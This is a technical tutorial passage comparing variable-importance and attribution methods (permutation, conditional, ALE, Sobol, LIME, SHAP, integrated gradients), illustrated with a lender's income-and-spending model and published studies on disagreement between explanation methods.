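The redrawn figure is exactly double the refitted one. The refitted model in effect fills in the average income for a given level of spending, so its only error is the real applicant's distance from that average. A redrawn income has its own distance from the average, and the two add up. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) prove in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* that this relationship holds for squared error whenever the model is the best possible predictor, however the data are distributed.

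The figures 2, 0.38 and 0.19 are correct answers to three different questions:

- How much do the model's predictions depend on the number in the income column, if income could take any value whatever the spending? (2)
- How much does this model rely on what income adds to spending, among people who could exist? (0.38)
- How much accuracy would the lender lose if it stopped collecting income and trained the best model it could without it? (0.19)

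The last figure is 95% of the outcome's variance, though it is much smaller than the first. A lender deciding whether to drop a question from its application form needs the last figure.

Someone checking whether a model uses a forbidden variable needs something closer to the first. Suppose that the data contain two identical copies of a column and the model puts all its weight on one of them. The other copy determines the value that would be redrawn, so the conditional importance is zero, and refitting the model without the column doesn't make it less accurate. Both results correctly show that the column is redundant, but they don't show that the original model depends on it entirely.

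Researchers disagree about whether redrawing and refitting measure the same thing. Molnar argues that their results should be interpreted differently, because redrawing concerns one model while refitting involves several. Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept the practical difference but argue that both methods estimate the same underlying quantity, which is a property of the data rather than of any model. Which view is more useful depends on the purpose of the inspection. A scientist who trains a model only to learn about the world can treat the two as interchangeable estimates, but a regulator examining the model a bank uses cannot, because that model may be far from the best possible predictor.

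*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how refitting can go wrong. It uses 5,000 simulated records with four variables, and the outcome is 2·x1 + x3 plus a little noise. The variable x2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1 but no effect of its own, and x4 is unrelated to everything else. A random forest had permutation importances of 6.67 for x1, 0.15 for x2, 1.82 for x3 and almost exactly 0 for x4. The true rule would give 8, 0, 2 and 0, so the forest had evidently learned to use x2 a little as a substitute for x1. A conditional test found no significant importance for x2 or x4.

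However, dropping x4 and refitting raised the error by 0.004, and this difference was highly significant in a statistical test. The error probably rose because removing the useless column also changed the training method. By default, the software considers a random subset of the variables at each split, and the size of that subset is the square root of the number of variables, rounded down. With four variables, each split could use the better of two, but with three, only one was considered.

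### When other variables stand in

Correlation makes permutation importance surprisingly large in the lender's model, but it can also make it too small. Scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* demonstrates this with a random forest of 100 trees, trained to tell malignant from benign breast tumours using measurements of cell nuclei such as radius, perimeter and area. The forest classified about 97% of new cases correctly. But shuffling any one variable reduced its accuracy by at most 0.012 on the training records, and on the new cases the changes looked like chance. The forest must use some of these variables to be so accurate, so their low importance scores are misleading.

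This happens because the variables can substitute for one another. If someone shuffles the radius, the trees that split on perimeter or area still vote correctly. For example, suppose a model predicts the average of ten nearly identical standardised columns, so each has a weight of 0.1. Shuffling one column adds a squared error of only 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, while shuffling all ten in the same order adds 2.

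Income and spending are as closely correlated as many of the tumour measurements, but neither can replace the other, because the outcome depends on the difference between them. An inspector therefore can't tell from the correlations alone whether permutation importance will be too high or too low for the purpose.

scikit-learn's remedy is to group similar variables. The developers computed the rank correlation between every pair of variables, turned it into a distance (1 minus its absolute value), and built a tree diagram that joins the closest variables first. They then chose a cut-off by eye, kept one variable from each group and trained a new forest. Its accuracy was still 97%, and its importance scores no longer suffered from so many substitutes.

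This remedy has drawbacks. The scores describe the new forest, not the original, and they depend on the cut-off and on which variable represents each group. The score for radius, for example, is really a score for its whole group. More seriously, a group may contain variables that are useful mainly in combination, such as income and spending, so it is essential to check the new model's accuracy, as the developers did.

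An inspector who has to keep the original model can shuffle a whole group of variables at once, moving each applicant's values together to preserve the relationships within the group. This shows how much the group matters, but not how much each variable in it contributes.

### Curves instead of scores

A single number can't show whether a higher income raises or lowers the prediction. A partial dependence plot can. To find its height at an income of v, the inspector sets everyone's income to v, leaves all the other variables alone and averages the predictions:

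PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, x_i,other)

For the lender, this average is v minus the average spending. Average spending is 0, so the result is v, and the plot is a straight line with a slope of 1, the coefficient of income.

A partial dependence plot averages one curve per applicant, each showing how that person's prediction would change if only their income changed. These are called individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. In the lender's model they are parallel lines, v − x2, so averaging them loses little information. In a model with f = x1·x2, the line has a slope of 2 for an applicant with spending of 2 and a slope of −2 for one with spending of −2. Plotting the individual curves shows these slopes, but their average is flat, so an inspector who saw only the partial dependence plot would wrongly conclude that income has no effect.

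Individual curves don't solve the problem of extrapolation, because both kinds of plot use unrealistic records, such as an income of 2 with spending of −2. In the capped model, the partial dependence plot for income has a slope of only 0.31 at an income of 2, because it averages over such records and the cap affects them. Nearly all real applicants with that income also have high spending, so the cap doesn't affect them and the model's response to a small change in their income has a slope of 1.

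Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, which Apley and Zhu introduced in 2020, avoid this by making only small changes to real records. The inspector divides the range of incomes into intervals that contain about equal numbers of applicants. For each person in an interval, they compute the prediction with income at the upper edge minus the prediction with income at the lower edge, keeping that person's own spending. They average these differences within each interval, add the averages up from left to right, and shift the curve so that its mean is zero. In the limit of very narrow intervals, the curve before shifting is

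ALE(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x1 | x1 = z] dz

from the lowest income up to x. The expression inside the integral is the average slope among people who actually have income z.

For the lender's model, every slope is 1 and the ALE plot is the same line as the partial dependence plot. For the capped model, the ALE plot still has a slope of almost exactly 1 at an income of 2. An ALE plot separates the effect of income from that of spending because each small comparison holds spending fixed. A plot of the average prediction at each income mixes the two effects, and its slope is only 0.1.

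Accumulated local effects plots can be harder to interpret when variables interact. In the model f = x1·x2, where x1 is income and x2 is spending, the slope with respect to income is x2, which averages 0.9z among people with income z. Adding up these slopes gives a U-shaped curve, 0.45·x1², where the partial dependence plot was flat. Both curves are correct averages, but over different people. No applicant follows the U, because each person's prediction changes with income in a straight line. The curve joins small changes in the predictions for different people, from those with low incomes and low spending at one end to those with high incomes and high spending at the other.

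### Sobol indices

Engineers had a similar problem before machine-learning models became common. They wanted to know which inputs of a slow computer simulation, such as a model of a nuclear waste store, account for most of the variation in its output. The usual tools are indices named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The main index of a variable is

Var(E[f | x_j])

which is how much the average output varies as x_j takes different values. The total index is

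E[Var(f | all variables except x_j)]

which is the variance that remains, on average, when every other variable is fixed. Analysts usually divide both by the variance of the output.

If the inputs are independent, the main index measures a variable's effect on its own, and the total index adds every interaction in which the variable takes part. The main indices then add up to at most the variance of the output, and the total indices add up to at least that variance. Independence is often a reasonable assumption in a simulation, where an engineer can set each input separately.

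This interpretation fails when variables are correlated. The lender's average prediction for people with income x1 is x1 − 0.9·x1 = 0.1·x1, so the main index is 0.01, or 5% of the variance. The total index is 0.19, or 95%. The model contains no interactions, yet the usual interpretation of this gap would be that income acts almost entirely through them. If the lender predicted x1 + x2 instead, the main index would be 95% and the total index 5%. The main index would then include the effect of the spending that accompanies a high income, while the total index would still reflect only the variation in income that spending doesn't predict.

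The total index of 0.19 equals the result of dropping income and refitting the model. Reyero Lobo and colleagues treat this as the underlying quantity and list seven ways to write it. Some use the true outcomes, some use only the model's predictions, and some use a second model. Surveys tend to put these versions in separate categories, which can hide that they all estimate the same number.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

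Conditional methods require plausible incomes for a given level of spending, which are hard to generate when there are many variables. The oldest solution is to shuffle values only within groups of similar records. With many variables, the groups have to be wide to contain enough people, and impossible combinations reappear. Burk and colleagues offer several alternatives in their software. One assumes that the data are jointly normal, which is fast but can't handle categorical variables such as type of employment. Another uses a special kind of random forest to generate values for mixed data, but needs more time and memory.

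Borgonovo and colleagues refine a method that shuffles residuals. An inspector predicts income from the other variables, shuffles the prediction errors, and adds them back to the predictions. For the lender, this means keeping 0.9·x2 and shuffling the remainder. If the data are not normal, this can still produce impossible values, such as one above 1 for a variable that must lie between 0 and 1. They therefore convert each variable to a normal scale by rank, shuffle the residuals there, and convert back. They prove that the new records follow the original distribution if the variables are jointly normal after the conversion.

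They tried this on a dataset of house values in 506 areas around Boston. Their linear regression with interaction terms explained about 92% of the variance in held-out data. Ordinary shuffling made the share of land zoned for large plots the most important variable, with a score of about 220. That is more than two and a half times the variance of the house values (84), which is the error of predicting the average value for every area. With restricted shuffling, its score fell to 0.72, and the property tax rate and access to motorways became the most important variables. The scores of a random forest trained on the same data hardly changed between the two methods, which fits the fact that a forest can't predict values beyond those in its training data.

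However, the size of the correction depends heavily on the method. A variant that uses knockoffs, artificial variables that imitate the correlations of the real ones, reduced the zoning score only to 54. Nobody knows the correct score for real house-price data, so the experiment shows that free shuffling gave an absurd result but not which of the two replacements is accurate.

Zhu and Apley reject conditional importance altogether. They take a model like the lender's and add a third variable that is independent of the others and has a coefficient of 0.5. Its total index is 0.25, larger than income's 0.19, although income's coefficient is twice as large. They consider underestimating income in this way as bad as extrapolating. Their own measure is based on ALE plots. For an additive model, it equals the variance of the variable's own term, which is 1 each for income and spending and 0.25 for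 the new variable.

The simplest version, the main importance, is the variance of the ALE curve. Averaging can hide interactions, so Zhu and Apley also developed a total importance. It links the small changes from similar records into many separate curves, instead of averaging them within each interval, and takes the variance over all the curves. In data on 17,333 hours of bicycle hire in Washington, D.C., whether a day was a working day had a main importance of 0.09 but a total importance of 0.56 (both as square roots of variances). The difference led them to an interaction with the time of day, since the model predicted rush-hour peaks only on working days.

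They tested the measure on simulated data with 10,000 records, in which x2 and x3 had a correlation of 0.9. By design, x1 and x2 mattered equally and x3 mattered less. They trained three models that predicted almost equally well and obtained these scores, again as square roots:

| Model | Permutation: x1 | x2 | x3 | ALE: x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 2.31 | 2.32 | 1.58 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.14 |
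| Boosted trees | 2.29 | 2.04 | 1.77 | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.17 |
| Random forest | 2.29 | 1.87 | 2.01 | 1.69 | 1.65 | 1.24 |

The ALE scores were close to the intended pattern for every model. Permutation importance was accurate for the neural network but wrongly ranked x3 above x2 for the random forest. Extrapolation is the likely cause of this error, because the tree-based models, especially the forest, predicted much less accurately than the network on separate test data without the correlations. On a laptop, the ALE measure took at most about three seconds per variable, while 50 shuffles for permutation importance took ten seconds to a minute.

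These results are good evidence that the ALE measure avoids extrapolation, but not that everyone should measure importance this way. Borgonovo and colleagues built two different indices from ALE plots and tested them on a model in which five variables have the same coefficient and two are strongly correlated. One index gave all five the same importance. Borgonovo and colleagues counted this against the index because they took the total Sobol index as the truth, and by that measure the two correlated variables should have scored much lower. By Zhu and Apley's standard, equal scores would have been correct.

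More experiments can't settle this disagreement, because the two teams define the right answer differently. Reyero Lobo and colleagues are probably correct that the definition should depend on the purpose. In their example, the number of rooms in a house and its floor area carry much of the same information about its price. Someone measuring what each contributes uniquely should discount both, but someone looking for variables useful for prediction should not. They propose only a minimal requirement, that a variable should score zero if and only if it adds no information about the outcome once the others are known. For the best possible predictor, permutation importance, conditional importance and the total Sobol index all meet this requirement.

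They also describe Verdinelli and Wasserman's correction, which connects the two standards by dividing the total index by the variance that a variable has left once the others are known. For income, this gives 0.19/0.19 = 1, the squared coefficient. But strong correlation makes the divisor very small, so a slight error in estimating it can change the result a lot.

### Shuffling components instead of variables

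All of these methods examine correlated variables one at a time. *Transforming Feature Space to Interpret Machine Learning Models* (Brenning, 2021) proposes changing them together, along the principal components of the data. This works on a model already trained on the original variables.

Let T be the transformation that turns a record x into its component scores w = T(x). As long as the analyst keeps all the components, T has an inverse that turns scores back into a record. Brenning defines a new function

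g(w) = f(T⁻¹(w))

which takes component scores, converts them into ordinary variables and passes those to the model. Nothing needs retraining. The inspector can then apply permutation importance, partial dependence or ALE plots to g as though the components were its variables.

For the lender, the inverse turns the level t1 and the gap t2 back into x1 = (t1 + t2)/√2 and x2 = (t1 − t2)/√2, so

g(t1, t2) = x1 − x2 = √2·t2

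Shuffling the level changes no prediction, so it adds no error. Shuffling the gap raises the average squared error by 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. This is twice the variance of the outcome, as expected when the predictions are still realistic but belong to the wrong people. The result shows that the model ignores the level and depends entirely on the gap. Because the data are jointly normal, the two components are independent, and the shuffled records look like real applicants. In other data, uncorrelated components may still depend on each other in nonlinear ways, so shuffling them can again create records that never occur.

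Brenning applied the method to detecting rock glaciers, masses of ice-rich debris that creep down mountainsides and show no ice on the surface. The data covered 1,000 points in the Andes of central Chile, half of them on rock glaciers with visible flow structures. Of the 46 variables, six described the terrain, such as the steepness of the slope. The other 40 came from filters that detect ridges and furrows in satellite images. Most of these texture variables nearly duplicated another, and a texture variable's highest correlation with any other was typically 0.92. A random forest classified 80.1% of points correctly when Brenning trained it in one part of the region and tested it in the other. Accuracy was 75.9% with the terrain variables alone and 69.6% with the texture variables alone.

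Inspecting the 46 variables separately was not much use. There were 46 ALE plots to read, and each texture variable had a very low permutation importance, for the same reason as the tumour measurements. A PCA of all the variables together mixed terrain with texture, so Brenning ran PCA on the texture variables only and left the terrain variables as they were. The first two texture components held 72% of the variance in the 40 variables, and the first three had meanings that specialists could recognise:

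- The first was close to an average of all the texture variables and measured how strongly striped the surface was. Higher values raised the predicted probability of a rock glacier.
- The second was high where the pattern was incoherent, without distinct, repeated stripes. High values usually lowered the probability, which makes sense because erosion gullies and jagged rock can produce stripes that don't repeat.
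- The third reflected variation in the width of the stripes.

Slope was the most important variable overall, but the first two texture components also ranked very high, and later ones added much less. The method revealed an influence that did not show up when Brenning shuffled the texture variables individually. A forest trained directly on components was slightly less accurate, at 79.1%, so there was no reason to replace the original model just to explain it.

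The study doesn't show that the forest's use of texture was correct, only that specialists found it plausible. The method also depends on components that people can name. Where they can't, Brenning suggests keeping one variable of interest and removing its linear relationship from all the others. For income, the lender would replace spending with the part that income doesn't predict, w = x2 − 0.9·x1, and the model becomes

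g(x1, w) = 0.1·x1 − w

If the lender now shuffles income, spending moves with it, and the error rises by only 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. This fourth figure for the influence of income measures how much the predictions depend on income when spending changes with it as it usually does.

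## What moved one particular prediction?

Permutation importance and the other measures of a variable's overall influence average over many applicants, but someone a lender has turned down will want to know about their own case. The usual tool is an attribution, which divides one prediction into a score for each variable. There are several ways to divide it, and for the same model and applicant the scores can differ tenfold.

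Take again the applicant at (2, 2), whose prediction of 0 is also the average prediction.

### Gradients

The simplest local method is the gradient, the list of the model's slopes at the applicant's record:

∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x1, ∂f/∂x2)

Each slope is the rate at which the prediction changes when one variable changes slightly and the others stay the same. For the lender's model the gradient is (1, −1) for every applicant, the same as the coefficients.

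Software computes the gradient of a neural network by working backwards through its layers, which requires access to the model's internals. An inspector who can only send queries can approximate each slope by raising one variable by a small amount h and dividing the change in the prediction by h. Neither approach helps with a decision tree or a random forest, because their predictions change in steps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere.

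Flat regions can make slopes misleading in other models too. For the applicant with an income of 1 and spending of −1, the lender's capped model returns its maximum of 1.5, and both slopes are zero. The zeros are correct for small changes, but they don't mean that neither variable mattered, since this person's income and spending are the whole reason the prediction is so high.

Two common variants build on the gradient. Gradient × input multiplies each variable's slope by its value, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the record, each with random noise added.

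### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Integrated gradients deals with flat regions by adding up slopes along a path. The inspector chooses a baseline x′, a reference record to compare the applicant with, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the applicant. The score of variable j is

IG_j = (x_j − x′_j) · ∫ ∂_j f(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, with α going from 0 to 1

This is the distance between the applicant and the baseline on that variable, multiplied by the average slope between the two. Software approximates the integral by computing the gradient at a series of points, so the method needs access to the model's internals.

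In the capped model, the path from the baseline, the average applicant at (0, 0), to the applicant at (1, −1) runs through the points (α, −α). The uncapped prediction along this path is 2α, which reaches the cap of 1.5 at α = 0.75. The slopes are 1 for income and −1 for spending until then, and zero afterwards. Income's score is therefore 1 × 0.75 = 0.75, and spending's is (−1) × (−0.75) = 0.75. The scores add up to 1.5, the difference between this applicant's prediction and the baseline's. This property, called completeness, holds for every differentiable model.

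In the lender's exact model, the applicant at (2, 2) gets +2 for income and −2 for spending against the same baseline. Other baselines give other scores:

| Baseline | Income | Spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on both, (0, 0) | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| One standard deviation above average on both, (1, 1) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Same income, average spending, (2, 0) | 0 | −2 | −2 |

All three rows are correct. The last row compares the applicant with someone who earns the same, so income cannot explain any of the difference. Sarpong and Commey make the same point in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (July 2026), with an example in which two variables interact. If f = x1·x2 and the record is (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives each variable half the credit, while the baseline (1, 0) gives all of it to x2.

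Many implementations use zero for every variable as the baseline. In the lender's standardised data, this is the average applicant. If the model took amounts in pounds, the baseline would be an applicant with no income and no spending, who is probably unlike anyone in the lender's records. In an image, zero usually means black. A black pixel then gets no credit, even if the prediction depends on it being black, because the formula multiplies by x_j − x′_j, which is zero for that pixel.

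Text has no obvious neutral input. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) tested integrated gradients on language models with an empty sentence as the baseline. The scores were highest on the earliest words and fell roughly exponentially through the text, which hid the word that decided the answer, "Columbia". This happened because these networks are known to direct a lot of attention to the first few positions, whatever text is there.

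### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs only the model's answers. The inspector generates records around the applicant, collects the model's predictions for them, gives nearby records more weight, and fits a small linear model g to the results. The fit minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty on complexity

where z is a generated record and the weight π(z) falls with its distance from the applicant. The coefficients of g are the explanation. For the lender's model they are 1 and −1, apart from some shrinkage due to the penalty.

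When the model isn't linear, the answer depends on how wide the neighbourhood is, and nothing in the model determines which width is right. Suppose the inspector draws records from a normal distribution centred on the applicant at (1, −1), gives them equal weight and fits an unpenalised linear model to the capped model's predictions. If the standard deviation is 0.1, almost all the records are in the flat region and both coefficients are practically zero. If it is 1, many records are below the cap and the coefficients are about 0.36 and −0.36.

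LIME's results also vary from run to run because it generates records at random. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) accounts for this in studying how LIME and a rival method respond when exact ages are replaced with age bands. It first repeats each explanation with different random seeds, then counts a change as large only if it exceeds 95% of the differences that repetition alone produces.

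### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, they start with every variable hidden and reveal them one at a time. Each variable's contribution is the change in the expected prediction when it is revealed. Since this can depend on what was revealed earlier, the method averages over all possible orders:

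φ_i = (1/d!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here d is the number of variables, the sum runs over all d! orders, S is the set of variables revealed before variable i, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the variables in S are known. Shapley proved that this is the only division with all four of these properties: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal scores, members who never contribute get zero, and the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the separate scores.

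The proof leaves v open, though, and someone has to decide what values the hidden variables take. One option is to draw them independently of the known ones, from the whole population. Another is to draw them given the known ones, from people who resemble the applicant. Applicants with an income of 2 have average spending of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the reverse is also true, so the expected predictions for the applicant at (2, 2) are as follows:

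| What is known | Hidden variable drawn independently | Hidden variable drawn given the known one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Income is 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 |
| Spending is 2 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 1.8 − 2 = −0.2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

With independent draws, revealing income first moves the expected prediction from 0 to 2, and revealing spending then moves it back to 0. In the other order, spending moves it from 0 to −2 and income moves it back to 0. Income contributes +2 and spending −2 in both orders, so these are also the averages, and they equal the linear contributions.

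When the unknown variable is drawn conditional on the known one, revealing income first moves the expected prediction from 0 to 0.2, and then revealing spending returns it to 0. Revealing spending first moves it to −0.2, and then revealing income returns it to 0. The Shapley values are therefore +0.2 for income and −0.2 for spending.

Exact calculation requires the value of every subset of variables, and there are 2^d of them. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 variables. Beyond that, people use approximations, most often those in SHAP, a method and software package that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. Its general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, resembles LIME in that it fits a linear function by weighted least squares. Its inputs are 0s and 1s that record which variables are known, and the weight of a subset with s of the d variables is

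(d − 1) / (C(d, s) · s · (d − s))

where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten variables, a subset of one or nine gets a weight of 0.1, and a subset of five gets one seventieth of that. With these weights, the fit over all subsets gives exactly the Shapley values. TreeSHAP, a version for tree ensembles, computes them much faster by following the trees' branches, so it needs the model's internals, whereas KernelSHAP needs only its answers.

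Sampling makes KernelSHAP unstable too. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) ran it five times for each record on one fixed neural network. On two datasets, the same variable came first in about 96–97% of runs. On a third dataset, of credit records, this fell to only 70% or 80%, depending on how the inspector chose the records used to fill in hidden variables. A credit applicant could therefore get a different "main reason" on a second request, even though the model and the application had not changed.

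For the applicant at (2, 2), the methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it needs | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The model's internals, or an approximation from queries | 1 | −1 |
| LIME, without a penalty | The model's answers | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, average applicant as baseline | The model's internals | +2 | −2 |
| Shapley values, independent draws | The model's answers and a set of records | +2 | −2 |
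| Shapley values, draws given the known variables | The model's answers and an estimate of how the variables depend on one another | +0.2 | −0.2 |

The first two rows are slopes, in units of prediction per unit of the variable. The others are contributions, in units of prediction.

### True to the model or true to the data?

The tenfold difference between the two kinds of Shapley value has caused a long argument. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with draws that depend on the known variables, but their software used independent draws as an easier approximation. Others then tried to improve the approximation.

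Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that these improvements were a mistake and that the approximation had been the right method. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the program. Income and spending may affect each other or share a cause in the real world, but inside the program the entered values affect only the output. To find the effect of one value, an experimenter sets it and leaves the others alone, so the remaining inputs should keep their usual distribution.

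Their example is a model f = x1 with two binary inputs that are always equal, each being 1 half of the time. The model ignores x2. If the unknown variable is drawn conditional on the known one, then for someone with x1 = x2 = 1, revealing x2 first raises the expected prediction from ½ to 1, because it shows that x1 is also 1. Revealing x2 second adds nothing, so its Shapley value is the average of ½ and 0, which is ¼, the same as that of x1. If the draws are independent, the Shapley value of x2 is zero.

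The main objection to independent draws is that they create records that never occur, as shuffling does in permutation importance, so the score depends partly on how the model extrapolates.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that neither choice is right in general. Their first case is a bank whose rejected applicants want to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, ranked each applicant's variables by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the ranking from independent draws. This result was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model those Shapley values are β_i(x_i − μ_i), the amount the model's score falls by when variable i is set to its average μ_i.

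In the second case, a biologist wants to know which genes affect the response to a drug and uses the model only to find them. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of them. They trained a lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Shapley values with draws given the known variables spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes than independent draws did. Training an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, had a similar effect with independent draws. That took seconds, while estimating the dependence between the genes, which draws given the known variables require, took six hours.

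Chen and colleagues also show that giving credit to a variable the model ignores can be useful. In a linear model of mortality that excluded body mass index, the index still received credit because it is correlated with variables the model did use. The same calculation could reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive variable its developers left out, though the researchers admit that a simple correlation analysis would also show this.

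Both answers for the applicant at (2, 2) are therefore correct. The +2 means that replacing this person's income with an average one, while keeping their spending, would lower the prediction by 2. The +0.2 means that someone who learned only this person's income would expect a prediction 0.2 above average, because people who earn that much usually spend nearly as much. When the unknown values are drawn given the known ones, even an average value can get credit. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0 gets +0.55 for income and +0.45 for spending, because spending of 0 is low for someone with that income. Independent draws give the same applicant +1 for income and 0 for spending.

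Chen and colleagues consider being true to the model the best choice for most uses of explainable AI. This seems right for a lender explaining its own decisions, because a score that credits a variable the model doesn't use is of little help to an applicant. But a score that is true to the model may depend on the model's output for applicants who could not exist, so the lender should check how the model behaves for them.

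### How often the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. When comparing results, they mostly looked at which variables ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought the scores could not be compared between methods.

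The researchers then measured these kinds of conflict for six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. On a neural network trained on records of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven variables each, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the variables in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more when there were more variables. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when they scored whole patches (a rank correlation of 0.90), while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, hardly agreed (0.001).

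Some of this conflict arises because the methods measure different things. On the defendants' records, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input consistently agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while the other two multiply slopes by distances. In the lender's model, the slopes for an applicant with an income of 0.1 and spending of 0.9 are equal in size, but the contributions are +0.1 and −0.9. An inspector who compared the rankings would report a disagreement that comes only from the difference in units.

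More recent measurements show the same pattern in larger models. *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) applied 12 methods to networks that were trained on more than 870,000 electrocardiograms to diagnose heart conditions. Agreement between different families of methods was uniformly low. Among methods that compare with a baseline, correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.96.

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, compared five methods on three networks that predict where proteins bind to DNA. The average rank correlation was below 0.4 for every pair of methods. The best-matched pair had a Jaccard similarity of 0.494 for their top 20 positions, which means that the two lists shared about 13 positions. Zhou and colleagues interpret this value as agreement on fewer than half of the positions, which is too harsh because the measure divides the shared positions by all the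 positions that either method chose, not by 20.

Explanations can also conflict when the method stays the same and the model changes. Arends and colleagues trained each of their networks ten times from different random starting weights. For most methods, the average correlation between explanations of the same recording was between 0.41 and 0.65. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) isolates this effect by applying SHAP to different models whose predictions agree, and attributes much of the remaining disagreement between explanations to the type of model. Two models can reach the same answer in different ways, and an accurate method should then give different explanations, so such results need not count against SHAP.

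### What practitioners do about it

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, pairs of conflicting explanations for the network trained on defendants' records. When participants saw a conflict, they chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient × input in only 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently it had appeared, and another third concerned whether an explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is worrying because someone looking for a fault in a model needs a method that can produce unwelcome results.

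According to the paper's summary, 86% of responses showed either arbitrary rules of thumb or no idea how to resolve conflicts. This figure covers only the 14 people who had met the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fits the model.

Genomics researchers mostly don't check whether different explanation methods conflict. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers and found that 86% used only one method, so no conflict could appear. A manual check of 100 of the papers agreed with the language model 98% of the time.

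Sarpong and Commey propose better reporting. Their central claim is that "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and they trace each method to up to five choices:

- what it means for a variable to be absent
- the baseline
- the path from the baseline to the record
- the distribution of altered records
- the rule for passing credit backwards through a network's layers, which some methods use in place of a path

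They offer a ten-item checklist for stating such choices. They think it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because each is correct under its own assumptions. That view fits the lender's figures well. But a list of assumptions doesn't show whether the score answers the question someone has.

### What some attributions cannot answer

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024) that popular attributions may reveal nothing about how a prediction would change if one variable moved within some range around its present value. Questions of this kind are common. An applicant may ask whether a higher income would help, and an auditor may check whether a model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray.

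The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate curves, one per variable, each variable's score depends only on its own curve. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes some values outside the range in question, and that the model comes from a family, such as neural networks, that includes functions made of a few straight pieces.

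The reason is easy to see in a model of the form h(x1) − x2. For the applicant at (2, 2), with the average applicant as the baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give income a score of h(2) − h(0). Three very different curves produce the same score:

| Effect of income, h | Score for income | Effect of a slightly higher income |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1 per unit throughout | +2 | Raises the prediction |
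| Rises by 2 per unit up to 1.5, then falls by 2 per unit | +2 | Lowers the prediction |
| Rises by 2 per unit up to 1, then stays flat | +2 | None |

Someone who sees only the +2 must give the same answer in all three cases. If they say "more income helps" with probability p, they are right with probability p for the rising curve and wrong with probability p for the falling one. They could do equally well by tossing a weighted coin without looking at the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any two different local behaviours and any score, there is a pair of models that show those behaviours but share that score. The specificity of any test based on the score (the chance of accepting a hypothesis about the model when it is true) therefore cannot exceed 1 minus its sensitivity (the chance of rejecting the hypothesis when the alternative is true), which is what guessing achieves.

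The theorem shows what we cannot learn from attribution scores that satisfy both completeness and linearity, which are compatible requirements. This is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's description of it, which is that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The gradient, which isn't complete, reliably answers the question for a small enough change.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in a family, and training may rarely produce such awkward curves. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising a variable would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it, within 10% of the variable's range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad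 and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

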